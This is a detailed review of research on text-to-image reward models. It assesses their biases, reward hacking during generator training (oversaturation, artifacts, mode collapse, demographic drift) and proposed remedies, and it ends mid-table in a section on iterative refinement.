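In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reward models one picture with two captions, one right and one wrong. The wrong caption might swap two objects' colours, reverse their positions or give the wrong number of objects. A reward model passes if it gives the picture a higher score with the right caption. Since the picture is the same both times, its beauty can't determine which caption gets the higher score.

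On questions about position, such as whether one object is above another, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. HPSv3 reached 85.9%, but the model it started from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had reached 97.0%. Across all the caption tests, preference training lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 76.5%, while raising accuracy on ImageRewardDB's human choices from 56.6% to 66.8%. Su and colleagues blame the training pairs, in which the winner often differs from the loser in style and flaws as well as in content, so a model can predict many votes from looks alone.

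A reward model could fail this test even if it ranks pictures perfectly for each prompt. Votes don't determine the constant f(c) added to all scores for a prompt c, so the model could score every picture lower under one of the captions. Some of the 12.9-point drop may come from this harmless shift.

Su and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence because they also tested it with the prompt held fixed. They trained a smaller model on about 120,000 pairs from ImageRewardDB and 37,000 pairs of captions that share a picture, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". It predicted 66.3% of the choices in ImageRewardDB, close to HPSv3's figure. When it was used to pick the best of 50 pictures from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its picks passed GenEval, compared with 62.4% for the next best reward model. With FLUX.1-Schnell, the figures were 78.1% and 75.7%. Training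 on captions seems to help with selection, though the gain is only about two percentage points and the rival models started from different networks.

Researchers can also vary the picture in a controlled way. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) built 365 pairs of pictures, one generated from the correct prompt and the other from an altered version, and had people check every pair. This avoids the problem of f(c), but the two pictures may again differ in beauty.

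### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

In *Position*, Guo and colleagues made following the prompt conflict with producing a beautiful image. They drew 300 captions at random from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four of twelve qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, from an existing rating guide. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for what the guide describes as bad for those qualities.

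Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. They were four versions of Flux, two of Stable Diffusion XL, three of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and Google's Nano Banana. A judge model, whose ratings agreed closely with people's, chose the picture in each pair that better followed the rewritten prompt. The researchers removed ties and checked whether each reward model, given the rewritten prompt, scored the picture the judge chose higher.

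HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that followed the prompt better in only 38.1% of pairs. The table compares this result with those of the other tests, and its figures for human choices come from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the versions of CLIP and HPSv2 differ slightly between tests.

| Score | Human choices, HPDv3 | Human choices, Multimodal RewardBench 2 | One picture, two captions | Deliberately ugly pictures |
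|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6 | 51.0 | 68.2 | 91.3 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 76.2 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 | 63.8 | 85.1 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 54.7 | 66.3 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 | 76.5 | 38.1 |

HPSv3 is the best of the five models at predicting votes and matching captions, but the worst at recognising an ugly picture when one was requested. That failure is therefore unlikely to come from an inability to identify what is in the picture. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, shows almost the opposite pattern.

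The error can be large. In one published pair, the rewritten prompt asked for a low-quality, noisy picture with poor lighting and no background detail. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched this description and 11.56 to the polished one made from the original caption. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 11.39 means odds of e^11.39, or about 88,000 to 1, that a rater with this prompt would choose the polished picture. These odds are rough because HPSv3 also estimates how much opinions vary, but a best-of-2 system would have discarded the picture the user requested. Other gaps were smaller, such as a pair scored 14.56 and 11.89, which gives odds of about 14 to 1.

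Not every reward model did badly. PickScore chose the correct picture in 85.1% of pairs, almost the same as GPT-5-Chat at 85.3%. But high accuracy on this test is weak evidence that a model's score depends on the prompt, because the correct picture is usually the uglier one, and a rule that always chose the uglier picture would do very well.

In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces with Nano Banana and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face above the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, another model that only matches pictures to text, did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases. The matching face was always the edited one, so any damage from editing would have counted against it. That could explain part of HPSv3's result, but probably not a rate as low as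 19%.

Generators trained on such scores had similar trouble. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux, a version of Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, made a picture that followed the rewritten prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. Its pictures also scored 0.27 for requested anger, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev, while its score for happiness was higher. However, the success rate of a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore was not significantly lower than the original's, although its pictures looked more conventional by other measures.

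### Photographs and paintings

Ugly pictures from a generator may simply be bad, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test with photographs whose flaws were probably deliberate. They searched AVA, a collection from photography websites, for blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects, and kept 2,928 photographs. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included the effect and one that described only the content. A generator made a clean picture from the second caption, and HPSv3 scored the photograph and the generated picture against the first caption.

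The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, even though its caption had left out the effect. The gap was 13.2 points for the look of decayed analogue film and about 8 for intentional blur. Each comparison was between a photograph and a generated picture, so these gaps may include a general advantage for generated pictures. Running the same comparison with conventional photographs from AVA would separate that advantage from a preference for clean pictures.

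About 10,000 paintings got an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of generators. The comparison is loose because the leaderboard uses different prompts. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. Guo and colleagues used BLIP to check that the captions fitted the paintings, and it gave the correct captions 0.996 and shuffled ones 0.086. They conclude that reward models recognise the content and still penalise it. But HPSv3 isn't built on BLIP, so the check is better evidence about the captions than about HPSv3.

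### Default taste and explicit requests

Guo and colleagues see this as a matter of user autonomy. They regard an image generator as a tool for carrying out its user's intentions, much like photo-editing software. If it beautifies a picture against an explicit instruction, the developer has made a decision that belonged to the user, and may have done so for its own reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity. Users who keep getting polished pictures may also adapt their taste to the model, which Guo and colleagues call "reversed alignment".

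HPSv3's data collection makes unusual tastes even less likely to influence the model. Almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, they had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement were used for training.

One reply is that most people who type a short prompt don't say what they like, so a picture that most people like is a sensible guess. Many of the requested "effects" would also be faults in almost any other picture. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste by default, but object when it does so against the prompt. They point to Nano Banana as a generator that does well at both widely liked pictures and pictures with the requested effects.

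The reply is convincing for prompts that leave taste open, but the experiments used prompts that specified it. A developer could accept both arguments and train a preference model to follow general taste unless the user asks for something else. It is less clear how much that would cost or how many people would benefit. A language model wrote the test prompts, so they don't show how often users want ugly pictures. Nano Banana's success shows that one system can do both, but the model is closed, so other developers can learn little from it about how.

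### Gender, race and sexualised pictures

Some features should not affect the score because the prompt doesn't specify them. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this with ReNO, the noise-adjusting method that Mannering and colleagues used, running it for 100 steps. ReNO doesn't change the generator, so any change in the picture comes from adjusting the noise to raise the score.

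The first set of prompts asked for full-body photographs of women and men in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. An automatic classifier labelled each picture as safe or as sexual to some degree. Optimising PickScore raised the share of sexual pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible person that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Such classifiers have their own biases and may flag women's bodies more readily, but the skin measurement doesn't depend on that judgement.

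The effect may well come from the Pick-a-Pic votes used to train PickScore, since earlier research found sexual abuse material in that collection. If so, the votes reflect what some users of one website wanted, and PickScore applies those preferences to other people's prompts, such as a request for a woman on a bike.

For race, the researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then optimised for each score and classified the person's race again. Averaged over Asian, Black and Latino subjects, 89.2% were classified as White after optimisation with HPS and 76.1% with ImageReward.

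Some drift would be likely whatever the score, because the search had found unusual noise for a generator that mostly produces White doctors. With a control score that depends only on fine detail in the picture, about 20% became White. The figure for PickScore was about 21%, so its effect beyond this drift is close to absent, while the effects of HPS and ImageReward are large. When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised HPS, only about 25% became White, which is further evidence that the score itself causes the change.

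The size of the effect is less certain. Each score had its own weight in the optimisation, so some may have changed the pictures more only because they had larger weights. The classifier also compares each picture with average faces in CLIP's internal representation. HPS is a retrained CLIP, so raising its score might change a picture's representation in CLIP more than it changes what a person would see.

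ImageReward also changed gender, turning more than 39% of women into men according to the classifier. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 and a prompt about a face rather than a job, and found mostly changes from men to women, so the direction seems to depend on the reward model and the prompt.

In a second experiment, the researchers scored, without optimisation, sets of pictures that were nearly identical except for the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even with unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which is based on a model's answer to whether the picture shows the text, ranked them high for flattering words and low for unflattering ones. For occupations, the scores favoured men or women roughly in line with their share of each job in United States labour statistics. The gaps were smaller when the picture included a uniform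 or a workplace, perhaps because these gave the reward model better evidence of the occupation than the person's gender did.

### Detail beyond the prompt

Scores that only measure the match with the prompt have a different fault. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP and reward models built on it undervalue richly detailed pictures. They approximate the CLIP score of a picture v and a text t as

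I(v; t) / √( I(t) × I(v) ),

where I(v) and I(t) are the amounts of information in the picture and the text, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Suppose that the prompt contains 4 units and two pictures both include all of them. If the plain picture contains 9 units in total, it scores 4/√36, or 0.67. If the detailed one contains 16, it scores 4/√64, or 0.50. The extra detail costs points although nothing from the prompt is missing. CLIP actually compares two vectors and doesn't measure information, so the formula is an analogy more than a derivation.

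To remove the penalty, Ba and colleagues' ICT score levels off once a picture matches the prompt well enough. It starts from min(CLIP/θ, 1), where θ is the threshold. A second model, HP, then scores the picture without using the prompt. For training and testing, the group took prompts and judged pairs of pictures from Pick-a-Pic, used a language model to enrich the prompts, and generated a third picture from each enriched prompt. They ranked this picture above the other two.

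| Score | Agrees with the human choice | Ranks the enriched picture above the human favourite |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% |
| ICT and HP combined | 66.4% | 100% |

Only the first column records human votes, and PickScore scores more than 8 points higher than the new models there. The second column is based on the assumption that the enriched picture is better. The averages of about 88% that supported ICT and HP in the group's later work on over-optimisation match the averages from this test, where two of the three comparisons involve the enriched picture. Those averages are therefore much weaker evidence about human taste than they appeared.

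The finding about CLIP is better supported. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on the CLIP score lowered its result on a separate aesthetics predictor from 6.29 to 5.18, while training on HP raised it to 6.45. Optimising only for the match with the prompt can evidently make a good generator much worse. But the predictor ignores the prompt, as HP does, so the gain from training on HP doesn't show that users wanted the added detail.

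An added detail can improve an image when the prompt leaves room for it. "Cat in red moccasins" doesn't mention a rug or evening light, but most people would probably like both. The prompt for the mug with "nothing else" still leaves the lighting open, so soft light is compatible with it, but the vase contradicts it. HP is computed without the prompt, so it can't distinguish these cases, and a score that penalises all extra detail would mark down the light along with the vase. Ban and colleagues try to make the distinction before scoring by sorting prompts into strict and open ones.

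To test whether a reward model makes this distinction, one can score the dull mug and the mug with flowers under the prompt with and without the words "nothing else". If the mug with flowers scores 1 point higher without those words and 1 point lower with them, the words have moved the gap by 2 points in the right direction. If it scores 1 point higher both times, the words had no effect on the gap. The arbitrary f(c) cancels because each gap compares two pictures under one prompt. Guo and colleagues computed the four scores needed for this test for every pair of ordinary and deliberately ugly pictures.

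## Image training experiments: what improves and what gets worse

A reward model with known biases can still be worth training on if it improves the generator's images more than it harms them. Researchers test this by comparing images the generator makes before and after training. In some experiments people compare the images, but many rely on additional automatic scores.

### Gains that people confirmed

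Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* and used it to train SDXL, then a leading open generator, on the judged pairs in Pick-a-Pic. Crowd workers compared pictures from the trained and original SDXL, choosing which they preferred given the prompt, which looked better regardless of the prompt, and which matched the prompt better. Five workers answered each question, and the majority decided the result.

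On PartiPrompts, a varied collection of test prompts, the trained model won 70.0% of comparisons for general preference, with similar results for looks and match to the prompt. On the HPSv2 test prompts, it won 64.7%. It also beat a larger version of SDXL that uses a second network to refine the picture, winning 69% and 64% of comparisons on the same two collections. These percentages count majority votes, which makes the lead look larger than it is. If workers leaned towards the trained model by the same margin on every pair, 61% of individual votes, still a clear preference, would be enough to win 70% of the majorities.

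In a newer study, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on the preference score HPSv2.1 with a method called D²-Align. They then showed 20 people pictures for 100 prompts from five models: the original FLUX, the D²-Align version, and versions trained with three rival methods, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO. The order was random, and nobody knew which model had made which picture. People chose D²-Align's picture as the best overall 48.2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Its share was 61.7% for detail and 52.2% for match to the prompt, but only 29.0% for colour.

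A share of first places among five pictures can't be compared directly with a win rate between two. The prompts also came from HPDv2, the collection used to train HPSv2.1, so the study provides little evidence about other kinds of request. But both studies show that training on preferences can produce pictures that people like better when they compare one from each model.

### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

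*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) tracks a range of scores during training to see which rise and which fall. The generator is Janus-Pro, an open model that can interpret and generate images. It builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, so any problems it develops can't be specific to diffusion models.

The researchers trained the model for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards. The first was the preference score HPS. The second came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that can check whether the requested objects are in the picture. The third came from ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the Grounding DINO reward.

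| Reward used in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Detector, ORM |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| HPS and detector | Both, moderately | No clear pattern reported |

Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive a picture is, and DeQA rates its technical quality. Three other held-out scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. PickScore is the most informative of the three because, like HPS, it was trained on people's choices, so it should have risen if optimising HPS had mainly made the pictures more likeable. The HPS run also broke down soon after step 1,200, and its published curves stop there.

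The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the colours were still oversaturated.

All four versions also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether reward models detect such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures. In each pair, people had labelled one picture as free of them and the other as faulty. A score was correct if it ranked the clean picture higher, and a tie counted as half.

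| Score | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS did no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score did worse, so training on it could encourage faults. When the detector gave the two pictures different scores, it was right 46 times out of 59 (78%), but it scored most pairs equally. A generator trained on it therefore gets hardly any signal about such faults.

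ArtifactReward is the researchers' remedy. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

A program repeatedly rewrote the question given to Qwen, using examples that the model had got wrong, and kept the versions that worked best. The researchers didn't retrain Qwen itself. The final question mentions irregular lighting and blending errors and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. It doesn't include the user's prompt, so the model can use only the picture to judge whether a strange feature was deliberate. The program needed only about 200 labelled pictures. The other scores weren't tuned for artifacts in this way, so the comparison somewhat favours ArtifactReward.

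### What the artifact reward changed

The researchers then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. They evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates each picture's realism, aesthetic quality and consistency with the prompt. The table gives realism scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
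|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. Consistency with the prompt also rose in all but one case, where it was almost unchanged. Aesthetic quality usually fell in the runs that used HPS. For example, when ArtifactReward was added to HPS alone, the small model's aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. That may be an improvement if the higher rating came from excessive colour. On a second benchmark, two fine-tuned language models also rated most of the results higher with ArtifactReward.

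Despite the hacking, HPS training without ArtifactReward raised the small model's realism above its untrained level, from 0.355 to 0.452, and every reward improved all three of GPT-4o's ratings for that model. In the larger model, HPS training lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475. The small model was probably poor enough for almost any training to help, while the larger one started out better and so could more easily get worse. A reward that improves a weak generator may therefore damage a better one.

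The researchers describe structural faults as a loophole that training exploits, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that reward models overlook faults. During training without ArtifactReward, the ArtifactReward score didn't rise meaningfully, so the faults weren't going away. We would expect the same result if Janus-Pro already produced faults such as bent rackets before training and the rewards didn't discourage them.

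The automatic ratings also conflict. In the small model, training on the detector or ORM lowered Aesthetic Score but raised GPT-4o's aesthetic rating. People labelled the 202 pairs, but the trained models' reported gains come from other models' ratings. A better test would be to have people blindly compare images from HPS training with and without ArtifactReward, especially since the two differ so visibly in colour.

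### Preference mode collapse

Even in a blind comparison, raters can miss a loss of variety if they see one picture at a time from each generator. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe preference mode collapse, a form of reward hacking in which the generator comes to produce a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as portraits that all have nearly the same face.

They built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. It contains 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

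- Faces: the prompts specify age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs, so lower is better.
- Styles: the prompts name 27 styles of art, such as Rococo. A program finds the real painting closest in style to each generated picture, estimates how large a share of a painting collection the generator can reach in this way, and divides it by the share that other real paintings reach.
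- Layouts: the prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. The score is one minus the average overlap between the positions of the objects in different pictures for the same prompt.
- Tones: the prompts ask for particular levels of saturation, brightness and contrast. The score adds up the standard deviations of the three.

The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev before and after training.

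| Training | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP added | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

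Flow-GRPO raised HPSv2.1 the most but lost about three quarters of the style coverage and 59% of the tonal spread. Only some held-out scores showed a problem. GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, fell from 0.663 to 0.517, but ImageReward rose from 1.670 to 1.703.

The fall in GenEval fits the design of DivGenBench, where the prompts specify most of the variety. A generator that gives everyone the same face also fails to produce the requested features. However, DivGenBench's scores measure only how much the pictures differ, so a generator that applied bright and dark tones at random could get a high tonal score without following any prompt.

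In a second study, Chen, Hu and colleagues asked 20 people which of the five generators best reflected the requested variety and avoided repetition. The study used 80 sets of pictures, 20 for each kind of variety. For tones, people chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and DanceGRPO 10.3%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained FLUX and 33.7% for D²-Align. For styles, they chose Flow-GRPO 8.6% of the time, FLUX 18.2% and D²-Align 37.3%, so people can evidently see the collapse when they look at sets of pictures.

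### Correcting the direction of the score

D²-Align tries to correct the reward model's taste. Like CLIP, HPSv2.1 scores a picture by comparing its vector with the prompt's. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture, which brought it closer to human judgement. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector b that shifts every prompt. If e₊ and e₋ are the prompt vector with b added and subtracted, each rescaled to length 1, the new prompt vector is

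e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋).

Apart from the rescaling, this moves the prompt by 2b. The program trains b for 3,000 steps while the generator stays fixed, then trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

It is less clear why this works. The program chooses the vector b to raise the scores of the untrained generator's own pictures, which isn't obviously the same as removing a bias. b may capture what FLUX's ordinary pictures have in common, in which case D²-Align would work partly by rewarding the generator for keeping those features.

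The generator also trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, so it may have had less time to collapse. But Flow-GRPO with CLIP reached the same HPSv2.1 score as D²-Align, 0.343, with about half the style coverage, so a smaller gain in the training score can't explain the whole difference. It could explain more of the result for DanceGRPO with the correction, whose HPSv2.1 score ended only slightly above the untrained model's. D²-Align is still the best supported of these remedies, because people judged both the quality and the variety of its pictures.

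### Unrequested people and missing backgrounds

In other training experiments, the faults depended on the reward. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3. It scores a picture in the generator's compressed form, before conversion to pixels. In one test, this halved the peak memory needed for training compared with HPSv3.

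Liu and colleagues then used it to train the same generator. At first the training score and the held-out PickScore rose together, but later PickScore stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and its pictures had become more like anime and illustration. The researchers had noticed that the reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people. They also warn that a score computed on compressed pictures may miss faults in the pixels.

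Adding an unrequested person is similar to adding the vase beside the mug. The drift towards illustration is harder to judge because it happened when prompts didn't ask for realism. An illustration is a valid response to such a prompt, and some users would prefer one. But if the generator produces illustrations nearly every time, users who expected a photograph have to start asking for one.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that training on preference scores led their generators to repeat favoured styles and colours. Training on GenEval alone caused more severe problems, and sooner. Backgrounds became simpler or disappeared, even when the requested objects were correct. GenEval gives a picture 1 point if it passes every check on objects, number and colour, and 0 otherwise, so an empty background does not lower the score. The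 shopkeeper with her mug might welcome an empty background, but someone who asked for a street scene would not.

In three of these experiments, PickScore showed no sustained rise while the training score rose and the pictures developed visible faults. It did not rise consistently in Janus-Pro, and it stalled in Liu and colleagues' run. In FLUX, it started at 0.240 and ended between 0.239 and 0.241 after DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO training on HPSv2.1. A flat PickScore may therefore be an easily computed warning sign when a developer trains on a different preference score, but a rise is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because PickScore has its own biases, including a tendency to give higher scores to sexualised pictures.

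### Limiting how far the generator moves

The most common protection against reward hacking is a KL penalty. Liang and colleagues found that it slowed the growth of the reward, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty in text models had much the same effect as stopping early. Liang and colleagues describe the similarity only qualitatively and give no human ratings of it, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

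Liu and colleagues also report that a KL penalty, limits on the size of each update, and continued training on the original objective each delayed the onset of hacking. A delay is useful if the developer stops training in time, and it provides more checkpoints at which to show people the pictures before the damage becomes severe.

He and colleagues object that a KL penalty holds back good changes along with bad ones. Their method, GARDO, applies it to only about 10% of the pictures in each batch, those whose training scores look least trustworthy. It measures a picture's uncertainty as

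U = (win rate by the training score) − (average win rate by two other scores),

where each win rate counts comparisons with the other pictures in the batch. The two other scores are Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If a mug with flowers beats 90% of the batch by the training score but only 40% and 50% by the others, U is 0.45, and the picture is likely to get the penalty. If the other two scores also like flowers and rank it above 88% of the batch, U is only 0.02, and training can make the flowers more common.

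The method therefore depends on the checking scores having different weaknesses from the training score. In the 202 pairs from the Janus-Pro study, Aesthetic Score ranked the faulty picture higher 58% of the time, and ImageReward was right only about two thirds of the time. If the training score also favoured faulty pictures, checks like these might miss the problem.

GARDO also periodically replaces the KL penalty's reference model with a recent version of the generator. This lets training keep improving on a poor original model, but the penalty no longer limits how far the generator can move from that original. To preserve variety, GARDO increases the reward for images that are both good and unlike the others.

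In a small artificial problem with several separate regions of high reward, a strong KL penalty kept the reward low and a weak one led the generator to collapse. GARDO reached the maximum reward and found all the regions. For image generators, He and colleagues report less reward hacking and more variety without slower learning, and support this with scores they didn't use in training. These results are encouraging, but unlike D²-Align's, they aren't based on people choosing between finished images.

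### Rewarding several qualities at once

A developer can also add a second reward that penalises faults the first one does not. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval and HPS together, the generator kept the requested objects and produced richer scenes. Reward hacking was milder and started later, but it could still dominate after long training, and they recommend stopping early.

Combining rewards has a drawback. A separate experiment compared training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together, with equal weights, to training it on each alone.

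| Score | Before training | Trained on this score alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |

Joint training achieved 93% of the GenEval gain but only 73% of the HPSv2.1 gain. Conflict between the rewards may explain some of the difference, as Liang and colleagues suggest. But all the runs had the same number of iterations, and the joint run divided its prompts equally among three collections, so the model also trained on fewer prompts for each reward. The starting values are low because the researchers switched off classifier-free guidance.

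The benefits were also partial in the other experiments. Combining HPS with a detector stabilised Janus-Pro but left the colours too strong. Adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage on FLUX from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the untrained model's 0.179. The evidence consists of scores and example pictures, so it doesn't show how people would weigh a richer background against a missed object.

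These combinations cannot correct a fault that none of their rewards measures. That probably explains why adding ArtifactReward to HPS improved Janus-Pro's realism more than adding the detector did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the detector raised realism from 0.475 to 0.570, while adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. The best reward to add may be a narrow one that targets a fault people have seen.

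### Learning from real photographs

Most of the pictures in preference datasets come from generators, so even the winner of a pair may have a deformed hand. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaced such pairs with real photographs and damaged copies of them. The researchers selected professional photographs with above-average colourfulness from HPDv3. A program located the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, redrew that part from the prompt, usually with a worse result. The researchers treated the original as the winner without asking anyone to vote, and discarded pairs in which the damage was hard to see.

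The generator first learns to make pictures more like the real photographs, then learns from the pairs with Diffusion-DPO. Chen, Deng and colleagues report that training with only 512 pairs gave results competitive with ordinary preference training for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, and that the method further improved generators that had already had preference training. These claims are based on automatic scores, including some from models trained on the kind of votes the method is meant to replace.

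A photograph and its damaged copy differ mainly in one known region, so the generator is less likely to learn an irrelevant difference from these pairs than from ordinary votes. A vote for the mug with flowers, for example, may be due to the light or the flowers. The generator could still learn to avoid the particular marks left by Stable Diffusion 1.5 without getting better at drawing hands.

The method also replaces users' choices with an assumption about what they want. Colourful professional photographs suit many requests, but not one for a faded snapshot or a pencil sketch. Selecting for colour could also encourage the same saturation that preference scores reward. Counting blind votes separately for photographic and non-photographic prompts would show where this training helps and where it imposes a style.

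## Experiments in which a model revises its own first output

Preference training changes what a generator produces for everyone. A system can also improve a single picture by using its first output as an input to a second attempt. Wan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*, group this with best-of-n as a way to use more computation on a request without changing the generator's weights. But many generators can't make good use of their earlier output without extra training, so researchers have to decide what counts as a better second picture and find examples to train on.

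### Feeding the previous picture back

The simplest design returns the previous picture without any comment on it. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *RRFC*, widened the input of existing image-to-image generators to hold a second picture beside the usual condition, such as a sketch. The extra slot is blank on the first pass. Each later pass receives the original condition c and the picture from the pass before:

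x⁽⁰⁾ = G(c, blank), x⁽ᵏ⁾ = G(c, x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

The training examples pair each condition with a known target picture y, and the criterion of improvement is closeness to that target. Hassani and colleagues measure it as

q(x) = ‖x − y‖₁ + β φ(x, y),

where ‖x − y‖₁ adds up the differences between pixels, φ measures how different the two pictures look to a neural network, and β sets the weight of φ. Lower values are better. In training, the generator makes several passes for each example, usually three, and the program minimises

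Σ w_s L(x⁽ˢ⁾, y) + λ Σ max(0, q(x⁽ˢ⁾) − q(x⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾)).

The left-hand sum adds up the ordinary training loss L over all passes, with weights w_s that never decrease from one pass to the next. The right-hand sum penalises any pass that is worse than the one before. If three passes have q values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45, that sum is 0.05, and a λ of 50 makes the penalty 2.5. A generator that returned the same picture three times would incur no penalty, so the incentive to improve comes from the left-hand sum. Training treats the earlier pass's q as a fixed number, because the generator could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the earlier picture worse.

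The penalty works only during training. Someone who supplies a sketch has no target photograph, so the program can't check whether its latest pass made the picture worse. Hassani and colleagues chose the number of passes, from zero to ten, by testing each trained generator on a separate set of pictures.

Training a diffusion model through several passes at once would take too much memory, because each pass already consists of many steps. For these models, the repeated passes happen only when the model is used, and a weaker penalty compares the output produced with feedback to the output produced without it.

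### Where RRFC helped and where it hurt

Hassani and colleagues tested six generators on three tasks, with 1,500 training pictures and 200 test pictures per task. One task was to generate a street photograph from a map showing where the road, cars and buildings belong. A segmentation program then labelled the generated photograph, and the score was based on how well those labels matched the map. The other tasks were to fill a hole in a photograph and to turn a sketch into a face. The table counts the statistically significant changes in each task's main score.

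| Task | What the main score measures | Better | Worse | Unchanged |
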